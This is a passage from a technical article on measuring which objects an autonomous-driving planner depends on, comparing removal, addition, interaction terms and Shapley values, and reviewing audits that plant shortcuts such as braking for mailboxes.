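| Two slow cars block both lanes | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | −20, −20 | 0, 0 | −20 |
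| Pedestrian crossing, then a red light | 40 | 13 | 28 | 13 | −15, 0 | −27, −12 | +12 |
| Two objects with independent effects | 40 | 37 | 35 | 32 | −3, −5 | −3, −5 | 0 |

The choice of method can affect safety. Lusvarghi and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could save computing power by giving irrelevant objects lower priority. If those priorities were based on removal, the vehicle might neglect both cars at the T-junction and pull out. If they were based on addition, it might neglect the slow car in the next lane and move into that lane. Their test could not reveal the second danger because the roads had only one lane in each direction.

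A positive interaction means overlap in this table because the objects reduce progress. If the outcome were delay, which the objects increase, the same overlap would give a negative interaction. The sign also depends on the formula. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) scores pairs of software agents that affect a shared outcome by subtracting both leave-one-out effects from the joint effect, which for two agents reverses the sign of the formula above. The paper labels positive scores as cooperation and negative ones as interference or redundancy. But the score is positive when either agent alone can earn the whole reward and negative when earning it takes both agents, so the labels are the wrong way round in these cases. Trying any such formula on a simple example first can reveal this kind of problem.

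### What removal implies for the later study

In their later study of PlanT 2.0, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez returned to removing one object at a time. Their labels therefore identify objects that make a difference when everything else stays in the scene, and can miss objects that duplicate each other's effects.

A queue of slow cars on a single-lane road shows how this could happen. If the tester removes the nearest car, the next one may be close enough to slow the ego vehicle almost as much. If the tester removes the second car instead, the nearest one still slows the vehicle. The study found no straight single-lane scene with more than one relevant object, and the researchers' explanation is that only the object directly ahead influences the vehicle. But removing one car at a time would tend to give the same result even if the planner responded to several cars in the queue.

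This also affects the study's conclusion about attention weights, because some of the objects that the weights singled out on these roads may have failed the removal test due to redundancy, and not only because of the high noise floor. In scenes with two relevant objects, the weights identified only about 48% of them. Redundancy does not undermine this finding, because an object does influence the plan if removing it changes the plan.

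### Why displacement lengths give false interactions

The interaction formula works for outcomes with a sign, such as progress, but not for displacement lengths. Suppose one object pushes the plan 1 m to the left and another pushes it 1 m to the right. With both objects present, the plan goes straight. The table gives the sideways position in metres, with left as positive, and the length of the shift from the empty-road plan.

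| Outcome | None | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Length of the shift | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Two responses can add exactly and still appear to interact strongly if only their lengths are compared. This happens, for example, when the responses are at right angles. If one object moves a waypoint 3 m back and another moves it 4 m left, both together move it 5 m, so the lengths give an interaction of 5 − 3 − 4 = −2 m.

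A tester who wants to use whole plans can avoid this by combining the positions before measuring any length. For each waypoint, the tester calculates

position with both − position with first − position with second + position with none

and then takes the length of the result. In both examples it is zero. For a claim about danger, it is better to use a signed outcome such as progress or clearance. Clearance should refer to one particular road user, who stays on the road while the tester hides objects from the planner. The smallest clearance to any of several road users can switch from one person to another between runs, which can also create an interaction.

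Even with signed outcomes, the size of an interaction depends on the scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a study of how genes and environment combine, shows that any non-linear change of scale creates interactions between effects that were additive. Suppose two objects each slow a vehicle from 10 to 9 m/s on their own, and to 8 m/s together. The interaction is zero for speed but 0.17 m for stopping distance, assuming braking at 6 m/s². This is another reason to choose the outcome before running the test.

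The T-junction result does not depend on the scale in this way. Three of its four values are equal, so the interaction is positive on any scale that gives more progress a higher number. The interaction between the two slow cars is likewise negative on any such scale.

### More than two objects

The interaction between two objects depends on which other objects are in the scene. Suppose a third car approaches the T-junction, and any one of the three is enough to make the ego vehicle wait. With the third car there, removing the first, the second or both changes nothing, so their interaction appears to be zero, although it is 20 m without the third car.

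The pattern reverses when three slow cars block three lanes. Any two of them have no interaction on an otherwise empty road because one lane is still free, but with the third car present, their interaction is −20 m.

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, therefore measure the interaction between each pair of inputs twice, once with all the other inputs present and once with all of them absent. They square the two results and average them. Squaring prevents opposite signs from cancelling, but it also hides whether two objects have overlapping effects or matter only together, so a driving test should report the two signed values separately. The two measurements also miss interactions that occur only when some of the other inputs are present and others are absent, though Tsang and colleagues consider such interactions unlikely.

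Testing every pair in both settings takes 2 + 2n + n(n − 1) runs for n objects. According to Lusvarghi and colleagues, a vehicle's own sensors may detect up to 30 objects. Testing every pair of 30 objects would take 932 runs, or about two and a half minutes at 160 milliseconds per plan. Testing every combination of them would take more than a billion runs, or over five years.

Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks face the same difficulty when they switch off one component at a time. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recommends also activating inactive components and, where possible, searching over sets of components. Mueller also points out that causes in neural networks often add up instead of fully replacing one another, in which case removing one still shows part of its effect. Full redundancy may be more common in driving, because a vehicle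 that has already stopped for one object cannot stop any further for another.

### A practical order of tests

A tester can avoid most of these runs by testing pairs only among objects that share a conflict area, meaning a part of the road where they cross or block the ego vehicle's route. The tester should find these areas from the model's plan for an empty road, because the plan for the full scene can miss them. In the T-junction example, the full-scene plan is to wait, and no other car crosses the path of a waiting vehicle.

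Suppose a scene has 15 objects. Four cars approach the junction, two more are in the road the ego vehicle will turn into, and the other nine are elsewhere. One possible design is:

| Step | What it can detect | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Run the full scene and the empty road | The total effect of all objects | 2 |
| Remove each object in turn | Objects that matter given all the others, including objects that matter only together | 15 |
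| Remove both objects of each pair within a conflict area | Two objects that can replace each other | 7 |
| Remove all four cars at the junction | Redundancy among three or four cars | 1 |
| Put each of the four back alone | Which cars are enough to make the vehicle wait | 4 |
| Remove the nine objects elsewhere | Effects that the choice of conflict areas missed | 1 |

This takes 30 runs per random seed, compared with 32,768 for every combination. The single removals give most of the numbers needed for the pairs:

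interaction = v(all) − v(all but first) − v(all but second) + v(all but both)

Measuring an interaction also takes more seeds than measuring a single effect, because an interaction combines four noisy outcomes instead of two. If the noise in each outcome is independent, reaching the same precision takes twice as many runs of each version, or four times as many in total. Using the same seeds in all four versions reduces the number of runs needed.

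Removing a group of objects together detects redundancy of any size, but does not show which objects mattered. Roelofs and colleagues deleted every road user that their labellers had marked as influencing the driver, to check that the forecasting models responded to them. They also found that the models' errors changed more when they deleted more irrelevant road users, so a larger group needs a larger control edit. If removing the nine objects elsewhere in the scene changes the plan more than this control does, the tester can split the group in half and remove each half separately.

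In camera images, one object can hide another. If a tester removes a van, the image editor has to fill in the area behind it with generated content, although a pedestrian might have been there. Group tests are therefore more reliable in a simulator, which can show what was behind the van, or with a planner that takes a list of objects as input.

### Overdetermined causes and the "but for" test

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Such effects are a problem for the usual legal test of causation, which is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of two fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire would have been enough, so neither passes the test, yet courts hold both people who started them liable. Removing one object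 from a scene is also a "but for" test, and it fails at the T-junction for the same reason.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis held in 1973 that an effect's dependence on an event is enough to make that event a cause, but that an event can also be a cause without such dependence. In a driving test, a clear leave-one-out effect is therefore good evidence that an object influences the plan, but the absence of an effect is not good evidence that the object has no influence.

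In a related case, one fire burns down the house before the other arrives, and courts hold only the person who started the first fire liable. The pedestrian and the red light in the earlier table are similar, because the vehicle stops for the pedestrian before it reaches the light. Removing either one alone doesn't change whether the vehicle stops, but if the outcome is progress, removing the pedestrian lets the vehicle drive 15 m further.

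Lawyers have proposed a similar remedy, asking whether the harm would still have happened exactly when and how it did. But with enough detail, almost everything counts as a cause. Plan shift has the same weakness. Removing one car at the T-junction might move the planned waiting position by a centimetre, and a tester who counts every shift would then call the car relevant for the wrong reason.

Under another legal test, something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect. At the T-junction, each car is a sufficient set by itself. On the road with two slow cars, both cars are needed to make a sufficient set, so each is a necessary part of it. This test identifies the right objects in both cases, whereas removal and addition each fail in one. However, the tester has to run sets of objects as well as single ones.

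In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) quantify a similar idea. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. At the T-junction, the tester has to remove one car before the outcome depends on the other, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. With three such cars, each has 1/3. The outcome already depends on each of the two slow cars, so each has a responsibility of 1.

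These degrees measure how close each object is to being decisive, but not how much it changes the driving. They add up to 1 at the T-junction and to 2 for the slow cars, so they are not shares of the total effect. To divide the 20 m of lost progress between the cars, a tester can average each car's effect over every order in which the cars could be added.

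## Dividing an effect among objects with Shapley values

An object's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the objects could be added to the scene. Lloyd Shapley introduced the method in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. In a driving test, it divides the difference in driving behavior between an empty road and the full scene into one share per object.

### Three objects on one road

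Suppose a slow car is driving ahead of the ego vehicle, a pedestrian is crossing between them, and another car is parked outside the lane. The tester runs the planner on all eight combinations of these objects and records the planned driving distance for each.

| Objects in the scene | Planned distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Lead car | 24 m |
| Pedestrian | 8 m |
| Parked car | 40 m |
| Lead car and pedestrian | 8 m |
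| Lead car and parked car | 24 m |
| Pedestrian and parked car | 8 m |
| All three | 8 m |

Together, the objects shorten the planned distance by 32 m. For each of the six possible orders, the tester adds the objects one by one and notes how much each addition changes the planned distance.

| Order | Lead car | Pedestrian | Parked car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, pedestrian, parked | −16 | −16 | 0 |
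| Lead, parked, pedestrian | −16 | −16 | 0 |
| Parked, lead, pedestrian | −16 | −16 | 0 |
| Pedestrian, lead, parked | 0 | −32 | 0 |
| Pedestrian, parked, lead | 0 | −32 | 0 |
| Parked, pedestrian, lead | 0 | −32 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−8** | **−24** | **0** |

For n objects, the same calculation in one formula is

Shapley value of i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

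Here v is the outcome with a given set of objects in the scene, and |S| is the number of objects in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the objects in S come before i.

The leave-one-out and add-one-in effects for the same scene do not add up to the total change of −32 m:

| Measure | Lead car | Pedestrian | Parked car | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | −16 | 0 | −16 |
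| Add-one-in effect | −16 | −32 | 0 | −48 |
| Shapley value | −8 | −24 | 0 | −32 |

Either the lead car or the pedestrian alone would keep the vehicle from driving the last 16 m. Removing one object at a time therefore attributes none of this distance to either object, while adding one at a time attributes all 16 m to each, counting it twice. The Shapley values split the distance equally, 8 m to each object.

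When only two objects have any effect, the Shapley value is always halfway between the other two measures. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) gives this two-object formula for a pair of simulated road users that try to make a motion planner fail. The outcome is how much the pair lowers the planner's score.

### The rules behind the division

Shapley proved that only one division satisfies all four of these rules:

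- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total change.
- **Symmetry:** two objects that have the same effect in every combination get the same share.
- **Nullity:** an object that changes nothing in any combination gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if an outcome is a weighted sum of two others, each object's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in those two.

Nullity does not follow from the other three rules, although *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) says it does. Dividing the 32 m equally satisfies the other three rules but violates nullity, because it gives the parked car a share of −10.7 m.

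Linearity is the hardest rule to defend as a matter of fairness. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) cites a game theory textbook that describes it as "mathematically convenient". Linearity is useful in testing, though, because averaging the shares calculated for each random seed gives the same result as dividing the average outcome.

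### Which outcome to divide

The lead car gets a quarter of the total effect when the outcome is planned distance, but none for other outcomes, such as whether the plan hits the pedestrian. Suppose the pedestrian is 10 m ahead of the front bumper and stays on the road in every run, while the tester hides objects from the model. The 8 m plan then stops 2 m short of the pedestrian, and the 24 m and 40 m plans hit the pedestrian.

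| Outcome | Lead car | Pedestrian | Parked car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned distance | −8 m | −24 m | 0 | −32 m |
| Clearance to the pedestrian | 0 | +2 m | 0 | +2 m |
| Collision with the pedestrian (1 or 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

If the planner's output is random, averaging the last row over many seeds divides the probability of a collision among the objects. If the pedestrian were removed from the world instead, there would be no collision to divide.

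Beechey and colleagues also distinguish an agent's behaviour from its outcomes. In their example, a vehicle follows road signs that show the direction and distance to its destination, and it turns at random if it cannot see the direction. At the first junction, the sign points right. Seeing the direction raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, so the direction's share in the action is 0.5. But both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the direction's share in the expected reward is zero. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map. The expected reward is 9 if the vehicle sees the direction and 4 if it does not, so the direction's share is 5.

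In this example, the action corresponds to a plan shift and the outcome to a collision. Beechey and colleagues withhold information only in the situation they are explaining, but to divide a collision among objects in a driving test, the tester has to hide the objects for as long as the hazard lasts.

### The baseline and the list of objects

The baseline is the scene to which the tester adds the objects. If the baseline is the empty road, the vehicle plans 40 m without the objects and 8 m with them, and the pedestrian's share of that change is −24 m. If the lead car stays in every run, the vehicle plans 24 m in the baseline, and the pedestrian accounts for the whole change of −16 m. Neither baseline is wrong, but a share means little unless the tester reports its baseline. This also applies to traffic lights and construction sites, which can be part of the baseline or objects to add.

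The shares also depend on what counts as one object. Kumar and colleagues show this with a model that receives the same information twice. On the road, the equivalent is a second pedestrian who walks beside the first, when either is enough to stop the vehicle after 8 m:

| How the tester counts the pedestrians | Lead car | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| As one group | −8 m | −24 m |
| As two objects | −5.3 m | −13.3 m each |

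The lead car's share falls by a third, although the scene and the model are the same. If a tester takes the objects from a detection program, the program's output determines how they are grouped. Setting a rule in advance, such as grouping people who walk together, is safer.

### How to represent an absent object

With camera images, the shares can depend on how the tester covers each object.

Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, compared three ways of covering objects. The method, PixelSHAP, outlines the objects in an image, covers different combinations of them, and asks a model the same question each time. The outcome is how similar the model's text answer remains to its original answer. Each question concerned one particular object, so Goldshmidt could count how often that object had the highest share. For Gemini 2.0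 Flash, the results were:

| Cover | Right object ranked first |
|---|---|
| Exact outline of the object | 59.6% |
| Rectangle around the object | 58.1% |
| Rectangle that leaves neighbouring objects visible | 67.5% |
| No Shapley values: choose the most central object | 37.5% |

An exact outline leaves a silhouette that the model may recognise, and a plain rectangle can also cover part of another object. The third option reduces both problems. GPT-4o wrote the questions and chose the right objects, so the test shows whether the top-ranked object was the one the question was about, but it gives no independent evidence that the tested model used that object.

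Filling the gap with realistic background, as in *What Do They See?*, works better when one object is removed than when many are. Shapley values also require images with nearly every object removed, and an image editor would have to invent much of such a scene.

### Dividing an unsigned displacement

If the outcome is the distance between each plan and the empty-road plan, the shares in the three-object scene are 8, 24 and 0 m. They differ from the signed shares only in lacking minus signs, because every object that has an effect shortens the plan. The shares can mislead when objects push the plan in opposite directions. Suppose one object moves the plan 3 m left and another moves it 1 m right, so together they move it 2 m left.

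| Outcome | None | First only | Second only | Both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 0 | +3 | −1 | +2 | +3, −1 |
| Length of the shift | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2, 0 |

The second object gets a share of zero, even though it moves the plan by 1 m in every combination. Alone, it adds 1 m of displacement, and when the first object is present, it cancels 1 m, so its contributions average to zero.

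To avoid this, the tester can calculate Shapley values separately for the forward and sideways position of each waypoint. Linearity guarantees that these shares add up to the change in each coordinate. Each object's two shares form a shift with a direction, and the tester can then measure its length. These lengths generally will not add up to the length of the total shift.

Another problem is that sampling noise inflates the shares. The empty-road plan has a distance of zero from itself, while random sampling might put every other plan 0.3 m away on average. If none of 15 objects has any effect, each still gets an expected share of 0.02 m. Rerunning the empty road with new seeds and using the new plan's average distance from the original as the baseline value removes this bias.

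### Cost and sampling error

Computing exact Shapley values requires a run for every combination of objects, which means 2ⁿ runs for n objects, or 32,768 for 15 objects. Permutation sampling estimates the values with far fewer runs. The tester draws random orders, adds the objects one by one in each order, and averages each object's effect across the orders. Every order starts from the empty road and ends with the full scene, so the tester needs to run those two scenes only once. With 15 objects, 64 orders take at most 64 × 14 + 2 = 898 runs.

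The sampling error of a share is

standard error = standard deviation of the object's effect over orders / √(number of orders)

In the three-object scene, the lead car's effect is −16 m in half the orders and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is 8 m. With 64 sampled orders, the standard error is 1 m, and the 95% interval for the car's share extends about 2 m either way. Halving the standard error takes four times as many orders. If an object's effect always lies between −32 m and 0, its standard deviation cannot exceed 16 m, so 64 orders give a standard error of at most 2 m.

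The estimated shares add up to the total change even after a single order, so a correct sum doesn't show that the shares are accurate. Running each order in reverse as well is a better safeguard. Each object then comes once before and once after every other object, which exactly cancels the sampling errors from interactions between pairs of objects. In the three-object scene, averaging any order with its reverse gives shares of −8, −24 and 0.

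Sampling takes more work when it requires image editing. *What Do They See?* needed 3,062 edited images to remove each object once across 210 scenes. Sampling 64 orders in the same scenes would take up to about 183,000 edited images.

Goldshmidt starts with an approximation that takes less compute, covering one object at a time, and cites a correlation of 92% between this approximation and exact Shapley values in earlier work on text. An approximation can correlate highly with Shapley values and still miss an important object. In the three-object scene, the leave-one-out effects have a correlation of 0.94 with the Shapley values, but the lead car's leave-one-out effect is zero.

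### Shapley interaction indices

Shapley values do not show whether objects overlap or matter only together. The two cars that each block a left turn get −10 m each, and so do the two slow cars that block both lanes between them. A Shapley interaction index separates the two cases by averaging the interaction effect of a pair over the other objects that might be present:

index of i and j = sum over all sets S without i and j of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S, i and j) − v(S and i) − v(S and j) + v(S)]

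The interaction index is +20 m for the cars at the junction and −20 m for the slow cars. In the three-object scene, it is +16 m for the lead car and the pedestrian, whether or not the parked car is there, and zero for the other pairs. When objects interact only in pairs, an object's Shapley value is its add-one-in effect plus half the sum of its interaction indices. For the lead car, this gives −16 + 16/2 = −8 m.

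The weights for each size of S add up to the same total. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) uses a closely related average to study how a robot's earlier and later inputs combine to affect task success. It also represents the sizes of S evenly, but describes its measure as distinct from the Shapley interaction index. The two have the same expected value if the sampling covers every size of S and sets of the same size are equally likely to be drawn.

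The index is an average, so it can hide a reversal. In the junction example with three cars, the index for each pair is 10 m, the average of 20 m when the third car is absent and 0 m when it is present.

### From forecasts to planners

*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to use Shapley values for traffic, but it applied them to the error of a forecast rather than to a change in a plan. It tested models that predict where a person or vehicle will go next, and measured how much the target's own past movement and each of its neighbours reduced the error. To remove a neighbour, it cut the connection through which the model receives information about that neighbour.

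On nuScenes and two sets of mostly pedestrian recordings, the target's own past received nearly all the credit. The neighbours' shares were close to zero, about the same as for a random road user inserted from elsewhere. The average error of one model, Trajectron++, stayed at 0.49 m on nuScenes when all neighbours were removed. On recordings of basketball games, removing them raised its error by 36%, and the other players' shares were clearly above those of a random player.

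This contrast makes the nuScenes result informative because it shows that the method can detect interaction when a model uses it. Makansi and colleagues summarise each scene by its largest neighbour share, which noise tends to inflate, but on nuScenes even the largest shares were small. They also caution that a small share does not prove that a neighbour has no influence on the target in reality, because the model may have failed to learn that influence.

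*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to five newer forecasting models and found that many neighbours made the forecasts worse. The table gives the average error of the best forecast for three of the models. "Helpful" neighbours are those whose Shapley values show that they improve the forecast.

| Model | All neighbours | Only helpful neighbours | No neighbours |
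|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 m | 0.961 m | 1.116 m |
| MTR | 0.700 m | 0.695 m | 0.893 m |
| BeTop | 0.988 m | 0.912 m | 1.221 m |

Some improvement in the middle column is unavoidable, because the researchers used the recorded future to decide which neighbours were helpful. Even if a model reacted to its neighbours at random, some reactions would happen to bring the forecast closer to that future. The improvement was tiny for MTR.

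When Jost and colleagues ran one trained QEANet model with five random seeds, the results mostly agreed on whether a neighbour helped. When they trained the model five times, the results from the five versions agreed about as often as random guesses would. A Shapley ranking may therefore be reliable for one trained model but not hold for another trained with the same design and data.

Studies of planners have mostly used methods related to Shapley values. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the images from six cameras into regions and ranks them by their influence on the plan. The method starts with every region covered and uncovers one at a time, always the one that adds most to a score. The score is higher for regions that reproduce the original plan on their own and whose removal changes the plan a lot.

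The method measures each region's influence by its gain when it is uncovered, so it uses one order instead of averaging over many. In the three-object scene, with equal weight on both parts of the score, it would rate the pedestrian three times as high as the lead car, the same ratio as the Shapley values. But with three interchangeable cars at a junction, it would give the second car zero.

The researchers then used the pattern of influence to predict which plans would collide. A plan that collided got a higher risk score than one that did not in about 77% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Scores based only on the number and positions of visible objects did so in 55% to 64%. The pattern therefore contains some information about the danger of a plan as a whole, but it does not identify the object in danger.

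### Objections and replies

Kumar and colleagues argue that both common ways of representing an unknown input have serious flaws. The conditional version fills in values that are likely given the known inputs, so it can credit an input that the model never uses. The interventional version fills in values regardless of the known inputs, so it can create combinations that never occur.

In the road-sign example, the vehicle only ever meets two signs, "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles". Suppose it follows the direction and ignores the distance. In the conditional version, a distance of 10 miles implies that the sign points right, so direction and distance each get 0.25 of the action at the first junction. In the interventional version, direction gets 0.5 and distance gets zero, but the calculation includes a sign that reads "right, 2 miles", which the vehicle never meets.

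Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version because a model's response to an impossible situation is hard to interpret. For a scene intervention, the interventional version fits better, since the tester wants to know what the model does when an object changes, not what can be inferred from the object about the rest of the scene. The choice may matter less than the dispute suggests, since Makansi and colleagues reached the same conclusions from their basketball data whether they removed a player or substituted a random one from another game.

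Removing objects can still produce unfamiliar scenes. If a lead car has stopped for a pedestrian, deleting the pedestrian leaves the car standing on an open road for no visible reason, and the planner's training data may contain no such scene. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who built models that discriminated illegally on real data but behaved differently on the artificial combinations of features used to explain them, which made the explanations look fair. Driving tests are less exposed to this problem than many others, because a road with fewer cars is a more natural input than a sign that contradicts itself.

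Kumar and colleagues discuss a remedy that counts only orders in which causes come before their effects. If the pedestrian were the reason for the lead car's position in the three-object scene, the pedestrian would always come first and get the full −32 m. This removes some implausible scenes, but it makes the shares depend on the tester's opinion about what caused what.

Another objection is that a Shapley value may not match any real change. In the three-object scene, adding the pedestrian shortens the plan by 16 m or 32 m, never by its Shapley value of 24 m. Someone who wants to know what would happen without the pedestrian needs the leave-one-out effect. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which data scientists misunderstood Shapley-based results and trusted them too much when deciding whether a model was ready for use. Reporting the leave-one-out and add-one-in effects next to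 each share would at least show two of the effects being averaged.

Three papers argue that Shapley values are unsound for explaining models. They count an input as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs that determines the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents functions for which a relevant input has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of inputs, some yes-or-no functions produce such misrankings. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the errors partly to the calculation including combinations of inputs that it should leave out.

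These proofs show that misranking is possible, but not how often it happens in models people use. They also show that a share of zero doesn't prove an object is irrelevant. Nullity guarantees zero for an object that never changes the outcome, but an object that shortens the plan by 5 m in half the orders and lengthens it by 5 m in the other half also gets zero.

### Why a fair share is not a danger ranking

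Shapley values divide the model's response, so an object that the model ignores gets a share of zero. Suppose a second planner ignores the pedestrian in the three-object scene, planning 24 m when the lead car is present and 40 m otherwise. The lead car's share is −16 m and the pedestrian's is zero, even though the vehicle is about to hit the pedestrian.

The shares don't rank the objects either when they divide collisions instead of planned distance. If five pedestrians stand side by side in the lane and seeing any one of them makes the planner stop, each gets a share of −0.2 in the collision outcome, while a pedestrian standing there alone gets −1. The five get smaller shares because the effect is divided among them, although they are in no less danger.

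*Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) divides the pressure on a planner among driving rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying in the lane, and compares each rule's share with the risk that follows in the same simulated drive. For collisions, it uses the risk over the next two seconds. Good avoidance can weaken the agreement between shares and later risk, because when a planner brakes in time for a pedestrian, the pressure on the plan is heavy but little risk remains afterwards.

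A tester can rank hazards without Shapley values by measuring the clearance to each road user or the braking needed to avoid them. The tester can then use Shapley values to see which objects the planner's response depended on.

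## Testing whether a measure finds the reliance that matters

Plan shift, hazard sensitivity and Shapley values can rank the same objects differently, and nobody knows the correct ranking for a real planner. To check whether a measure works, a tester can first apply it to a simple planner whose rules the tester wrote.

The tester plants a shortcut in a planner, such as a rule to brake for mailboxes. The scenes also need objects that must affect the driving, such as a pedestrian in the lane, and objects that cannot, such as a tree far from the road. A good measure distinguishes the justified response to the pedestrian from the unjustified response to the mailbox, and stays near zero for the tree.

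A tester can also train a known response into a real planner, as Theodoridis and colleagues did with ReCogDrive.

### A planner with planted shortcuts

Guo and colleagues built a test of this kind for CADET, their method for auditing a planner without retraining it. They call reliance spurious if removing an object shifts the plan even though the object cannot physically affect the vehicle.

They generated 400 scenes, divided about equally between sunny weather, rain and night. Their rule-based planner brakes for vehicles and pedestrians that are in its lane or about to enter it. They gave it two shortcuts, one for mailboxes in all conditions and one for billboards in sunny scenes only. The last two columns below, influence and plausibility, run from 0 to 1.

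| Object | Number | Should the planner brake? | Does it brake? | Average influence | Average plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead or cutting in | 402 | Yes | Yes | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Pedestrian | 153 | Yes | Yes | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Tree | 851 | No | No | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mailbox | 204 | No | Yes | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Billboard | 171 | No | In sunny scenes | 0.25 | 0.00 |

An object's influence is the plan shift when the tester removes it, relative to the other objects in the frame:

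influence = plan shift from removing the object / largest such shift in the frame

Its plausibility estimates whether it could physically affect the vehicle:

plausibility = detection confidence × the larger of (path overlap, urgency) × class weight

Path overlap is how far the object, or its predicted movement, extends into the vehicle's lane. Urgency rises as the time to collision falls, and is zero for objects that stand still beside the road or move away. The class weight is higher for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The audit score combines the two:

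audit score = influence × (1 − plausibility)

The method flags reliance on an object as spurious if the object's score exceeds 0.5. It never flags an object with a plausibility of 0.6 or more. The full formula also has a term that raises the score of objects whose influence varies between conditions, but this term had no effect in the generated scenes.

### How well the score found the shortcuts

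Of the 1,781 objects, 255 were cases of spurious reliance. A rule's precision is the share of the objects it flagged that were among these 255, and its recall is the share of the 255 that it flagged.

| Rule for flagging an object | Precision | Recall | Objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 38% |
| Low plausibility | 0.19 | 0.91 | 67% |
| High influence that varies between conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 27% |
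| Audit score | 0.95 | 0.89 | 13% |

Influence alone flagged many objects wrongly, but it did measure whether the plan depended on an object. Trees had almost no influence, so nearly all the false alarms were vehicles and pedestrians that the planner was right to brake for. Judging whether a plan should depend on an object requires information beyond influence.

A measure based on plausibility alone flags hundreds of trees that the planner ignores. A measure that looks for influence that varies between conditions misses the mailboxes, because the planner brakes for them in all conditions. It also flags pedestrians, because the planner is designed to be more careful around them at night.

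The audit score's precision of 0.95 partly reflects how Guo and colleagues built the scenes. They made objects irrelevant by placing them away from the lane, and plausibility depends largely on whether an object is in or approaching the lane. The result shows that the score works when an object's position and movement settle whether it matters, but not how well it works in other cases.

The researchers also planted the shortcuts themselves, and these were fairly easy to find. When the planner's shortcuts were weaker, F1 (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.92 to 0.61. A trained network might have shortcuts of a different form. Suppose a planner slows down whenever it sees at least one parked car, even on the far side of a wide road. If there are three, removing any one doesn't change the planner's behavior, so each car's measured influence is zero. A stricter test would have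 one team plant the shortcuts and another team look for them without knowing what they are.

### A stability test that a repair passes automatically

Guo and colleagues also use the audit to repair a planner. They hide the flagged objects from the planner and rerun it. To check the repair, they measure stability, which is 1 minus the average plan change when they delete irrelevant objects.

Their first version of this test deleted objects with low plausibility. They noticed that a repair can pass it without fixing anything. If the repair hides every low-plausibility object from the planner, the test deletes objects the planner already can't see, so the plan cannot change. This repair scored exactly 1.00 on all four versions of their planner.

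They therefore tried two other tests. One deletes stationary objects that the scene generator placed well clear of the lane. The other inserts a new irrelevant object and runs the audit, the repair and the planner on the scene with and without it.

| Repair | Delete objects with low plausibility | Delete objects placed clear of the lane | Insert a new object | Objects hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
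| None | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.822 | 0% |
| Hide everything with low plausibility | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 67% |
| Hide flagged objects | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.969 | 13% |

The insertion test is better because it adds an object after the first audit, so nobody can fit a repair to that object in advance. Guo and colleagues also claim that no repair can pass the test by deleting objects, but their own results contradict this, because a repair that hides two thirds of the scene still scores 0.993. That repair also hides the inserted object, because the object is outside the lane.

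They warn against interpreting stability on its own, and they test whether the repaired planner still responds correctly when a real hazard changes. But this test doesn't distinguish between the repairs either. The standard planner scores 0.69 with no repair, with the flagged objects hidden, and with everything implausible hidden. Hiding everything implausible does no harm here because the scenes contain no roadside objects that matter. Adding such objects to the scenes would reveal the harm this repair can do.

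### Vans, traffic lights and half-seen pedestrians

On real roads, many objects outside the lane matter. The table applies the plausibility formula to six hypothetical objects, each of which shifts the plan more than anything else in its frame. The class weight is 1 for all six.

| Object | Plausibility | Audit score | Flagged? | Is the planner right to react? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stopped in the lane, detected with confidence 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | No | Yes |
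| Mailbox far from the lane | 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Parked van that may hide a child | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian standing at the kerb | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Red traffic light beside the road | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian in the lane, detected with confidence 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |

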